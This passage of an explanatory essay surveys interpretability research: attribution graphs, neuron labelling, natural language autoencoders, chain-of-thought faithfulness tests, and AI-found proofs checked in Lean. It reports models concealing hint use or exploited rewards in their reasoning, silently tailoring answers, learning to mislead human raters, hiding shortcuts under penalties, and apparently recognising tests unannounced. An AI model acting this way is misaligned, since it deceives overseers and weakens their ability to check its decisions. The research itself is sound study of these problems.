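A single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues trained a replacement for the neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles the sparse autoencoder that Goodfire used on Pleiades, but instead of reproducing the values it receives, it takes the values entering a group of neurons and predicts the values that come out. It can therefore stand in for the calculation:

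$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{k}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the list of values entering the neurons at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ contains the components' scores, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the predicted output. JumpReLU sets every score below a threshold to zero. The sum lets a component contribute to the predicted output of its own layer and every later one. Training reduces the gap between the prediction and the neurons' real output and penalizes the use of many components. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million components, about 235 of which are active at a typical token.

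The predictions are never perfect, so for each prompt (the text given to the model), the researchers add corrections, called error nodes, that make up the difference. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which record which tokens it drew information from. The corrected replacement produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. However, nobody can interpret the corrections, and the graph doesn't explain why attention moved information where it did.

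With attention fixed, the link from an earlier component $s$ to a later component $t$ is a simple product of the earlier component's score and the strength of the connection:

$$\text{link}_{s \to t} = a_s \times w_{s \to t}$$

A component's input is the sum of all the links into it. Suppose a "Texas" component has a score of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" component, and a "capital" component has a score of 3 and a connection of 0.4. The links are 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which total 3.2. If the threshold is 2.5, "say Austin" is active, and removing either link would switch it off.

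Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A program estimates how strongly each component influences the output along every possible path, then removes the weakest. This pruning usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the amount of behaviour explained by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off for one prompt that asks for an acronym:

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
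|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from components still in the graph, rather than from errors or pruned parts.

People then label the components by hand, reading snippets of text in which each component was most active and checking which words it makes more likely. They also group components that do the same job in this prompt. In one acronym, three components responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough.

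The graph describes the replacement model, so its links are only hypotheses about the original model. To test a link, the researchers reverse a group's scores inside the original model and see whether later groups and the answer change as expected. They chose their labels and groups before running these tests. The procedure guarantees some agreement between the results and the graph, because it holds the layers being altered at values that match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's answer the most important evidence.

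### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. A heatmap might highlight "Dallas" and "capital" in either case.

In the graph, components for Dallas activate components for Texas. The word "capital" activates components that make the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas and capital components both help activate a third group, which makes the model more likely to say "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does take two steps, although a shortcut that skips Texas also contributes.

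They tested this by changing one group at a time:

| Change inside the model | Answer |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Words that aren't capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

The California components came from a matching prompt about Oakland. Substituting them into the model's processing of the Dallas prompt made it answer with California's capital, though that prompt never mentioned California. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas. The researchers could also substitute places that aren't American states, but this sometimes required a stronger intervention.

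### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. The graph shows two parallel calculations. One estimates the size of the total and arrives at "near 92". The other uses only the last digits. A component that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to "the sum ends in 5". The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers did not find it in the graph. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add separately, through training that rewarded correct predictions.

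Suppressing the components for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. The size of the total stayed about right, so the two calculations seem to be separate. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6, so the graph predicts the model's behaviour only roughly. The graph is also incomplete, so something like carrying could still happen in a part nobody can read.

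The same last-digit component turned up in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the component with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A reviewer who saw only the written account about carrying the 1 would have had no reason to connect addition with citations.

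### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from those successes. The figure is based on their own judgment, not on a test of whether someone could use a graph to predict the model's next answer. Even in the successful cases, they think they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

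No single number measures how much a graph leaves out. The Haiku transcoder's predictions had a normalised error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a smaller, 18-layer model entirely on its replacement, without corrections. On texts where the original model had been right but not very confident, the replacement chose the same next token only 50% of the time. In one sample graph from that model, components supplied 80% of the important nodes' input, and 61% of the influence could be traced back to the words of the prompt.

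The largest gap in these graphs is attention. When the model correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it chose B because a component had marked B as the correct option, but not how the model arrived at 1945 as the year the war ended. Unusual text is also hard to trace. One prompt asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, and nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

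Some simplifications that make a graph readable also make it less faithful. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which Denmark completes. A graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark components reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merged the repeated steps, which shortened the average path from 3.7 links to 2.3 but hid the reinforcement. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the shorter graph is less accurate.

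Someone with a trained eye can spot the main mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours. Testing that understanding takes longer. Anthropic estimates that the whole process takes a few hours of human effort for prompts only tens of words long.

Later work has changed the tools, but none of it seems to include a success rate or reading time comparable to these. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace answers through the model's own neurons, which avoids the work of training a replacement model and the errors it introduces. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. On questions like the Dallas one, small sets of neurons linked a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. Ameisen and colleagues had found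 in 2025 that graphs built from neurons did clearly worse than graphs from their own method, so how well neurons work depends on the tracing method and perhaps on the model.

Other researchers are working on attention. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaces the attention calculations of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with components too. Some components represent the information to be retrieved for a token and others the information a token can supply, so in principle a graph could show why information moved between tokens.

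### Why components are hard to name

In the addition example, researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each component was active. They found that many of the labels they had based on ordinary text were wrong. For example, they had thought the component for 6 plus 9 simply meant "the sum ends in 5", because a number ending in 5 usually came next. Most topics have no such complete list of cases, and Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be worse there.

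A component can also be narrower than its label. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a component that was active in all of them, but found none. Each component that favoured "during" was active in only some of the contexts, and these components were narrower in larger transcoders. Other components are broader than their labels. For example, one of the Texas components in the Dallas graph is active in texts about Texan law and government, which were irrelevant to the question.

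Labels usually describe what activates a component or neuron, but a reader of a graph also needs to know what effect it then has. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, describes a neuron in an open model that pushes the output towards "John". The neuron has this effect both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when a prompt asks who wrote one of the Gospels. Its automatic description, based on the texts that activate it, does not mention John.

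Since nobody can label millions of components by hand, language models now write most descriptions. Researchers usually score a description by testing what a second language model can predict from it, a form of forward simulation. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used three such tests on an open model from Alibaba.

In the detection test, the second model read a passage and used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is easy because a description such as "Colorado" would distinguish a passage about Denver from a recipe even if the neuron responded to every American state.

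The simulation test is harder. The second model guesses how active the neuron will be at each token, and the researchers put those guesses into the network in place of the real values. The score is

$$\frac{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{guessed}}}{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

where $L$ is the network's prediction error with the neuron switched off, with the guesses, or with the best restoration possible. If switching a neuron off raised the error from 2.00 to 2.10 and the guesses brought it back to 2.027, the score would be 73%. That was the overall result, for moments when the neurons were strongly active.

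In the last test, the second model wrote new text to activate the neuron. These passages activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that passes this test has identified something that activates the neuron, but it may miss other triggers.

### Are single neurons already readable?

Anthropic built its transcoder because researchers believed that individual neurons responded to too many unrelated things to be interpretable. A well-known neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which concepts share neurons, and sparse autoencoders are meant to separate those concepts. Two projects in 2023 seemed to confirm that the problem was severe. In one, the median neuron of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In the other, about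 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who started the second project while at OpenAI, now thinks the field misread the evidence. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity, and the two sides can have different meanings.

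Cammarata proposes, as an alternative to superposition, that a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its uses were unrelated.

The 90% figure comes from preliminary checks and depends on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with the threshold for weak activity and warns against treating it as precise.

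Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion in November by studying what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The "John" neuron shows how both sides can have a point. The Gospel and the password tool are unrelated, so the neuron looks tangled to someone who studies its inputs, but it contributes the same thing to the output both times.

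Even if every neuron had a clear name, a person would still have to read many of them. Tigges and colleagues found that keeping only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons selected in each layer raised their model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In a model with 40 layers, that would still be 12,800 neurons for one token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed if the error was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about 20 times as many per token.

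These results are consistent with Cammarata's, because a neuron can have one clear function in a calculation that is far too long to read. But they matter more to a reviewer, who needs to follow a whole decision. Another response, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), points out that outsiders can't tell whether the findings apply to commercial models with secret designs, although the writer expects at least some findings to apply.

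*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A readable neuron takes little work to use because it needs no further training, but a bank or hospital that cared mainly about catching problems would probably choose the classifier.

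### Turning internal values into sentences

Each written description in Anthropic's 2025 graphs belongs to one component and stays the same for every prompt. Methods from 2026 instead describe what a model represents at a particular moment.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that a model is ready to use at some point in its calculation, even if it never writes them. A Jacobian is a table of gradients that shows how a small change in each internal value would affect each later value. The lens averages these tables over many tokens and uses the average to convert a layer's current values into words. The researchers also changed the internal values to test whether this changed the model's behaviour.

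An average can be wrong for a particular case, and some tokens give very noisy gradients. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) sort the internal values into clusters, average each cluster separately, and mostly discard the clusters that produce poor results. Their version more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

A list of words still leaves the reader to work out how they fit together. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, writes full descriptions. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first receives a list of internal values, $h$, and writes a description. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the list:

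$$h \;\to\; \text{description} \;\to\; \hat h$$

Training adjusts both copies to bring $\hat h$ closer to $h$. If the model had represented a user as probably a nurse, a description that mentioned nursing should allow a better reconstruction than one that didn't.

This check does not require anyone to know the right description in advance, but the training does not explicitly reward readable or faithful text. Suppose the first copy writes "a nurse in Leeds" when the internal values contain nothing about Leeds. If the second copy has learned to ignore place names, the training does not penalize the false detail. The two copies could in principle also develop a private code, in which an odd phrase stands for something unrelated.

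Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the descriptions in other ways. In all three Claude models tested, the descriptions became more informative, as training went on, about facts that could be inferred from the text, such as a user's occupation. The researchers also compared findings from individual cases with results from other interpretability methods and with how the model behaved when they altered the prompt. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped them find cases where the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested without saying so.

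The sentences are much easier to read than a graph, but a fluent description can be plausible even if it isn't faithful, which is the problem Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. Someone who reads "the model suspects fraud because the address is new" can't tell from the sentence whether the address affected the decision. As with a probe of a chess network, the internal values may contain information that the model never uses.

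### A doctor reading a graph

Tracing might show a reviewer that a model's answer relied on a diagnosis the prompt never named, as in one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples. They described to Haiku a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and it suggested asking about visual disturbances. In the graph, the pregnancy and, less strongly, the blood pressure activated components for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Those components then activated components for other symptoms of preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia components, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

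A doctor could judge this reasoning without knowing what a transcoder is, because every box in the simplified diagram has a medical name. The diagram also includes the intermediate diagnosis, which a list of Shapley values would omit. But the doctor would have to trust the specialists who labeled the components, grouped them and left some out, because checking those choices takes a different kind of expertise.

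The specialists can't always work out the reasoning either. In another example, a man had become breathless and had swollen ankles, and Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. The swollen ankles activated components for heart failure, which made sense. Components for a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart were also active, but the listed symptoms contributed little to them. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses. These were textbook cases, and real patients are often more ambiguous.

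Anyone can now try tracing on some open models. Anthropic (2025) released its software that May, with a website for exploring the graphs. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list several groups' versions, which work with small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. The tools need access to a model's internal values, which customers of commercial models don't normally have. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graphs of little use without an interactive display, and they warn that the display takes time to learn.

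Anthropic's use of this research has moved towards investigations by specialists. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had turned from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. This includes finding out why a model did something harmful and explaining it to the public. Spending a few hours of expert time is reasonable after a serious incident, but fraud analysts in the retailer's experiments spent only about a minute on each payment.

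## Reasons and proofs that language models write

A graph of a language model's internal steps takes a specialist an hour or two to understand, but anyone can read reasons written in plain language. Many current models, called reasoning models, write out their working before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought.

The advantage of a chain of thought over an explanation written after the answer, such as Haiku's account of carrying the 1, is that it can affect the answer, because each new word depends on the words already written. But the answer also depends directly on the prompt, so a detail in the prompt can influence the answer without appearing in the chain of thought.

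### Planting a hint

To test for this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong answer. The hint might be that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of them, the rate is 25%.

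Anthropic researchers measured that rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, using six kinds of hint. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the unfaithful reasoning in that experiment tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so a reviewer could not take detail as a sign of faithfulness. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for a reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

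Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7%. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear link to their size. The kind of hint also mattered:

| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
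| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% |

A sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed too few answers to compare. In their reasoning, the models were most likely to mention hints that involved breaking the rules. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Written reasoning may therefore be better at exposing suspicious influences than at listing everything the model used.

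These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young's main method used another language model to check whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method counted any reasoning that contained certain keywords, and used other language models to judge the rest. The overall rate under this second method was 82.6%. For the professor hint, the rate was 97.3% instead of 53.9%, presumably because the reasoning often mentioned the professor without using the professor's opinion as a reason.

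DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition, and the model may have changed between the studies. Young also counted every change to the hinted answer, so some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint.

A reviewer who sees only the final answer will learn much less than one who also reads the reasoning. A simple keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero.

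### Preferences picked up from emails and notes

Few people put false hints in their questions, but AI agents often read a user's emails or notes and may adjust their answers to suit the user. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 open models. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model had information suggesting the user was liberal or conservative. This information was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it came in the user's message or through a software tool.

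The researchers counted only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without this information. They also set a stricter standard than a mention. The reasoning had to state the decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. Their main measure was the share of all answers that followed the preference without such a statement:

$$\text{unstated adoption} = \text{share that follow the preference} \times (1 - \text{share of those that state it})$$

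If half the answers follow the preference and the decision to do so appears in the reasoning in 60% of those cases, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference without that decision appearing in the reasoning.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came through a tool, and also when they had to infer it from raw material. They adopted the preference without stating it 3 to 21 percentage points more often when it came through a tool than when it came in a user message. An instruction to name the source of every relevant fact narrowed that gap in seven models, but in four of them mainly by increasing unstated adoption from user messages.

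Gema and colleagues then asked another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers in transcripts from eight of the models. It achieved an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, where guessing gives 0.5. Adding the reasoning to the conversation and final answer raised the score by at most 0.02, with no clear gain when the preference came through a tool.

A hint test can also fail reasoning that is faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to reconsider option C, and the model then finds good arguments for C. A chain of thought that gave those arguments but left out the professor's opinion could still accurately describe how the model settled on C.

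Researchers can also alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. In experiments on Claude models that Young describes, they cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that the answer depended on the reasoning more in some tasks than in others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, but that models may keep writing long after they have settled on one. A reviewer therefore has more reason to trust the working for a long calculation than the reasons for an answer that the model could have given immediately.

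### Predicting the model and persuading the reader

If a person understands a model's reasons, they should be better able to predict what it will do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a 2023 paper by Yanda Chen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, illustrates this with a model asked whether eagles can fly. The model answers yes and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer yes for penguins too. If it answers no, the explanation was misleading, even though the original answer was right. Asking about a different bird also avoids leakage, because the explanation reveals only the model's answer about eagles.

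The researchers tested explanations from GPT-4 and other models on factual questions and on judgments about which of two responses was better. The explanations often led people to expect the wrong answer to related questions. Explanations that looked more plausible were no better at predicting the model's behaviour. Newer models may do better. Explanations improved predictions in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, but other language models made those predictions, not people.

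Written reasons have a clearer effect on whether people accept an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. The contradictions were useful to these readers because they exposed weak answers.

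In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even when the extra text did not make the answer more accurate. People generally overestimated how often the models were right. Their confidence became more accurate when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect how certain the model was.

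An earlier experiment by Si, Goyal and colleagues compared a language model's explanations with search results as an aid to fact-checking. Its 80 participants worked faster with the explanations and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on the explanations too much when these were wrong. Showing participants arguments for both sides reduced this over-reliance but did not make them significantly more accurate than people who used search results.

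### What slows a reader down

A careful reader could resist a persuasive explanation by checking it, but checking takes time. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) measured how much time different kinds of complexity add. Its results come from the 452 of 600 online participants who passed the practice questions.

Participants saw a list of rules and an imaginary AI system's advice about what to feed an alien or which drugs to give it. They had to decide whether the advice followed from the rules. One rule might define "windy" as any time the alien is coughing or checking the news, and another might prescribe fruit and grains for windy weekends. Because the advice was about aliens, participants could not rely on what they already knew about food or medicine.

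| Added complexity | Extra seconds, food | Extra seconds, drugs |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| One more term in a rule's conclusion | 1.3 | 1.7 |

On these figures, a ten-line explanation takes 26 to 30 seconds longer to check than a two-line one, about half the time the fraud analysts spent on an entire payment. The effects of longer conclusions, and of repetition in the drug version, could be due to chance, because the researchers made many comparisons.

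Accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed and had excluded those who did badly during practice. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time might make more mistakes instead of slowing down.

Narayanan and colleagues found that people were 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rules repeated "coughing or checking the news" than when the rules defined it as "windy" and used the new word. They had expected definitions to help, but in a short list, a definition is one more line to find and remember. The result may not apply to long texts, where repeating a complicated idea many times would be worse than naming it once.

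A follow-up study, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), added tasks that resemble forward and counterfactual simulation. New concepts again affected performance more than repetition did.

These experiments measured how easily people can follow a rationale, not whether it is faithful to how a system made its decision. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, and no AI system had used them. A person could correctly confirm that the rules lead to a recommendation of fruit and still be wrong about how a real system chose it.

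### Training models to write solutions people can check

Developers can also try to make the model's writing easier to check. In 2024, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model only to solve school mathematics problems correctly could make its solutions harder to follow. Their paper, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, proposes a remedy with two kinds of writer and a much smaller model as a checker.

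The checker learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A "helpful" writer earns a reward when the checker accepts its correct solutions, and a "sneaky" writer earns one when the checker accepts its incorrect solutions. The checker then trains on their latest work, and the process repeats. As the sneaky writer gets better at hiding mistakes, the checker gets better at finding them, and the helpful writer has to make its solutions clear enough for a weak reader to verify.

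The researchers then asked people to judge solutions in limited time. As training progressed, people judged the helpful writer's solutions more accurately, even though the training had involved only the small model and not people. They judged the sneaky writer's solutions less accurately, so the same method also produces a model that is good at deceiving people. Training for clarity also meant that the helpful writer solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers.

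The method needs problems whose answers the trainers already know, because the rewards depend on whether each solution is correct. Without such problems, a developer might reward whatever people approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, also from 2024. After training on human approval, a model was no better at answering questions about long passages, but the rate at which people with a few minutes to check accepted its wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points. On programming tasks, the rate rose by 18 points.

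Neither method rewards a model for describing how it reached its answer. The model may find the answer in some other way and then write a clear solution for the reader. Training on what the reasoning contains can also hide information. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which penalizing stated shortcuts made them less visible but did not show that they had become rarer.

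### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, readers can check a proof with a program instead of relying on how persuasive it sounds. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps or a few basic axioms, whether a person or a network wrote it. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

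In October 2026, a proof found by an Anthropic model overturned two long-standing assumptions in computer science. The standard method for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of $n$ numbers add up to zero, takes about $n^2$ steps. The standard method for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of $n$ points takes about $n^3$ steps. Most researchers believed that nobody could lower either exponent. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a note from two years earlier that lists many people's failed attempts among the reasons for this belief, with the caveat that failure is not mathematical evidence.

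*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives new exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a billion numbers, $n^{0.0008}$ is about 1.017, so the new 3SUM method would save less than 2% of the steps even if each step took no longer than before. The result matters because researchers had argued that dozens of other problems were hard by assuming that the exponents could not go below 2 for 3SUM and 3 for APSP. Many of those problems now have faster methods too.

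To illustrate the central idea, suppose there are two lists of $N$ people each, $D$ clubs, and a selection of pairs with one person from each list. The task is to count the clubs that the two people in each selected pair share. Earlier researchers had shown that a fast enough method for this kind of task would give faster methods for 3SUM and shortest routes.

A row of ones and zeros can record which clubs a person belongs to. If Ana's row is (1, 0, 1) and Ben's is (1, 1, 0), multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, so they share one club. The two obvious ways to do this for many pairs were to check the selected pairs one at a time, or to use a fast method for multiplying whole tables of numbers, which gives the answer for every possible pair, including those not selected.

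The new method starts from a 1982 table-multiplication method by Don Coppersmith and skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted pairs. With 100 clubs and a tenth of all pairs selected, checking the selected pairs one at a time takes about $10N^2$ operations, and computing every pair takes slightly more than $N^2$. The new method takes about $0.75N^2$, ignoring constant factors. This formula requires at least $D^{18}$ people on each list, or $10^{36}$ for 100 clubs.

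### Certain before anyone understands it

The model found the method by accident. An Anthropic employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic designs that relied on a related problem being hard. Instead, it found a faster way to solve that problem, in a session of 16 million tokens with no human input. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 800 hours to read that much text, assuming three-quarters of a word per token.

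In September, Anthropic gave the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who specialise in this area. They worked to understand and simplify it, replaced one part of the argument with known results, and extended it to further problems. After they finished the paper, another Anthropic model checked its main results in Lean, including every earlier result they depend on.

Checking the proof in Lean shows that the theorem is true, but not which idea makes the method work. Alman and Vassilevska Williams say the key idea is to skip unneeded operations, and they attribute its success to an algebraic identity by Arnold Schönhage that Coppersmith had used. They had tried a similar approach with other identities and failed. They don't know whether any other identity would work, and think it would be interesting to understand why if none does. They also don't know whether the task stays hard when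 the number of clubs is much larger.

The proof is a justification in Miller's sense, because it gives a reason to accept the result and does not describe how the network reached it. Someone who follows every line will learn why the method is fast, but not why the model used Schönhage's identity when experts with much the same approach had not. The record of the session might help explain this, but it is written reasoning, so it could leave out whatever led the model to the identity.

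The omission does no harm for this theorem, because a proof is just as valid if its author found it by luck. A reviewer of a loan refusal or a drug dose can't as easily ignore how the model reached its decision, because nobody can prove from a patient's record that one dose is best.

In a similar case the same month, OpenAI released a proof, with a Lean version, that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula, and the hypothesis held that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables. Two researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, soon posted their own proofs. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) praises both for aiming at simplicity instead of the best possible bounds, and recommends O'Donnell's version to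 anyone who wants to understand the argument. OpenAI also arranged for three specialists, including the two who introduced the hypothesis in 1999, to verify and study its proof.

A computer-checked proof can also be too long for anyone to read. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians first proved in the 1990s. Reading one line per second without a break would take 150 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* states that the proof took about eleven days, relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no unproved placeholders. A mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same work told The Next Web that people learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what computers can now formalise.

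### Authors who must explain their proofs

People can now use AI to publish correct theorems they don't understand. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, have changed their rules for 2027 partly for this reason. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes a concern that people will give talks on their AI-generated papers and be unable to answer basic questions about the results.

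Authors may still use AI, but they must disclose any substantial use and take responsibility for the paper. STOC's *Call for Papers* limits each person to five submissions, and each paper's main ideas should appear within its first 10 to 12 pages. The committee may reject a paper without a full review if its central ideas are too hard to find, even if the proof is correct.

Each submission also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears and explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties they overcame. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides and with organising the talk, but a human author has to give it. The video can't supply a proof missing from the paper. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

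Despite the limit on submissions, the STOC website lists 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and more than the 1,200 to 1,600 that the committee had thought reasonable to expect. Authors will not hear the decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to say how many papers the videos will affect.

A recorded talk is also a fairly weak test of understanding, because nobody can interrupt with questions. An author could rehearse an AI-written explanation of the club method without being able to say what would go wrong if the pairs were no longer a small selection. A reviewer would have to ask the author that question, in person or in writing.

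## What testing on known answers can and cannot show

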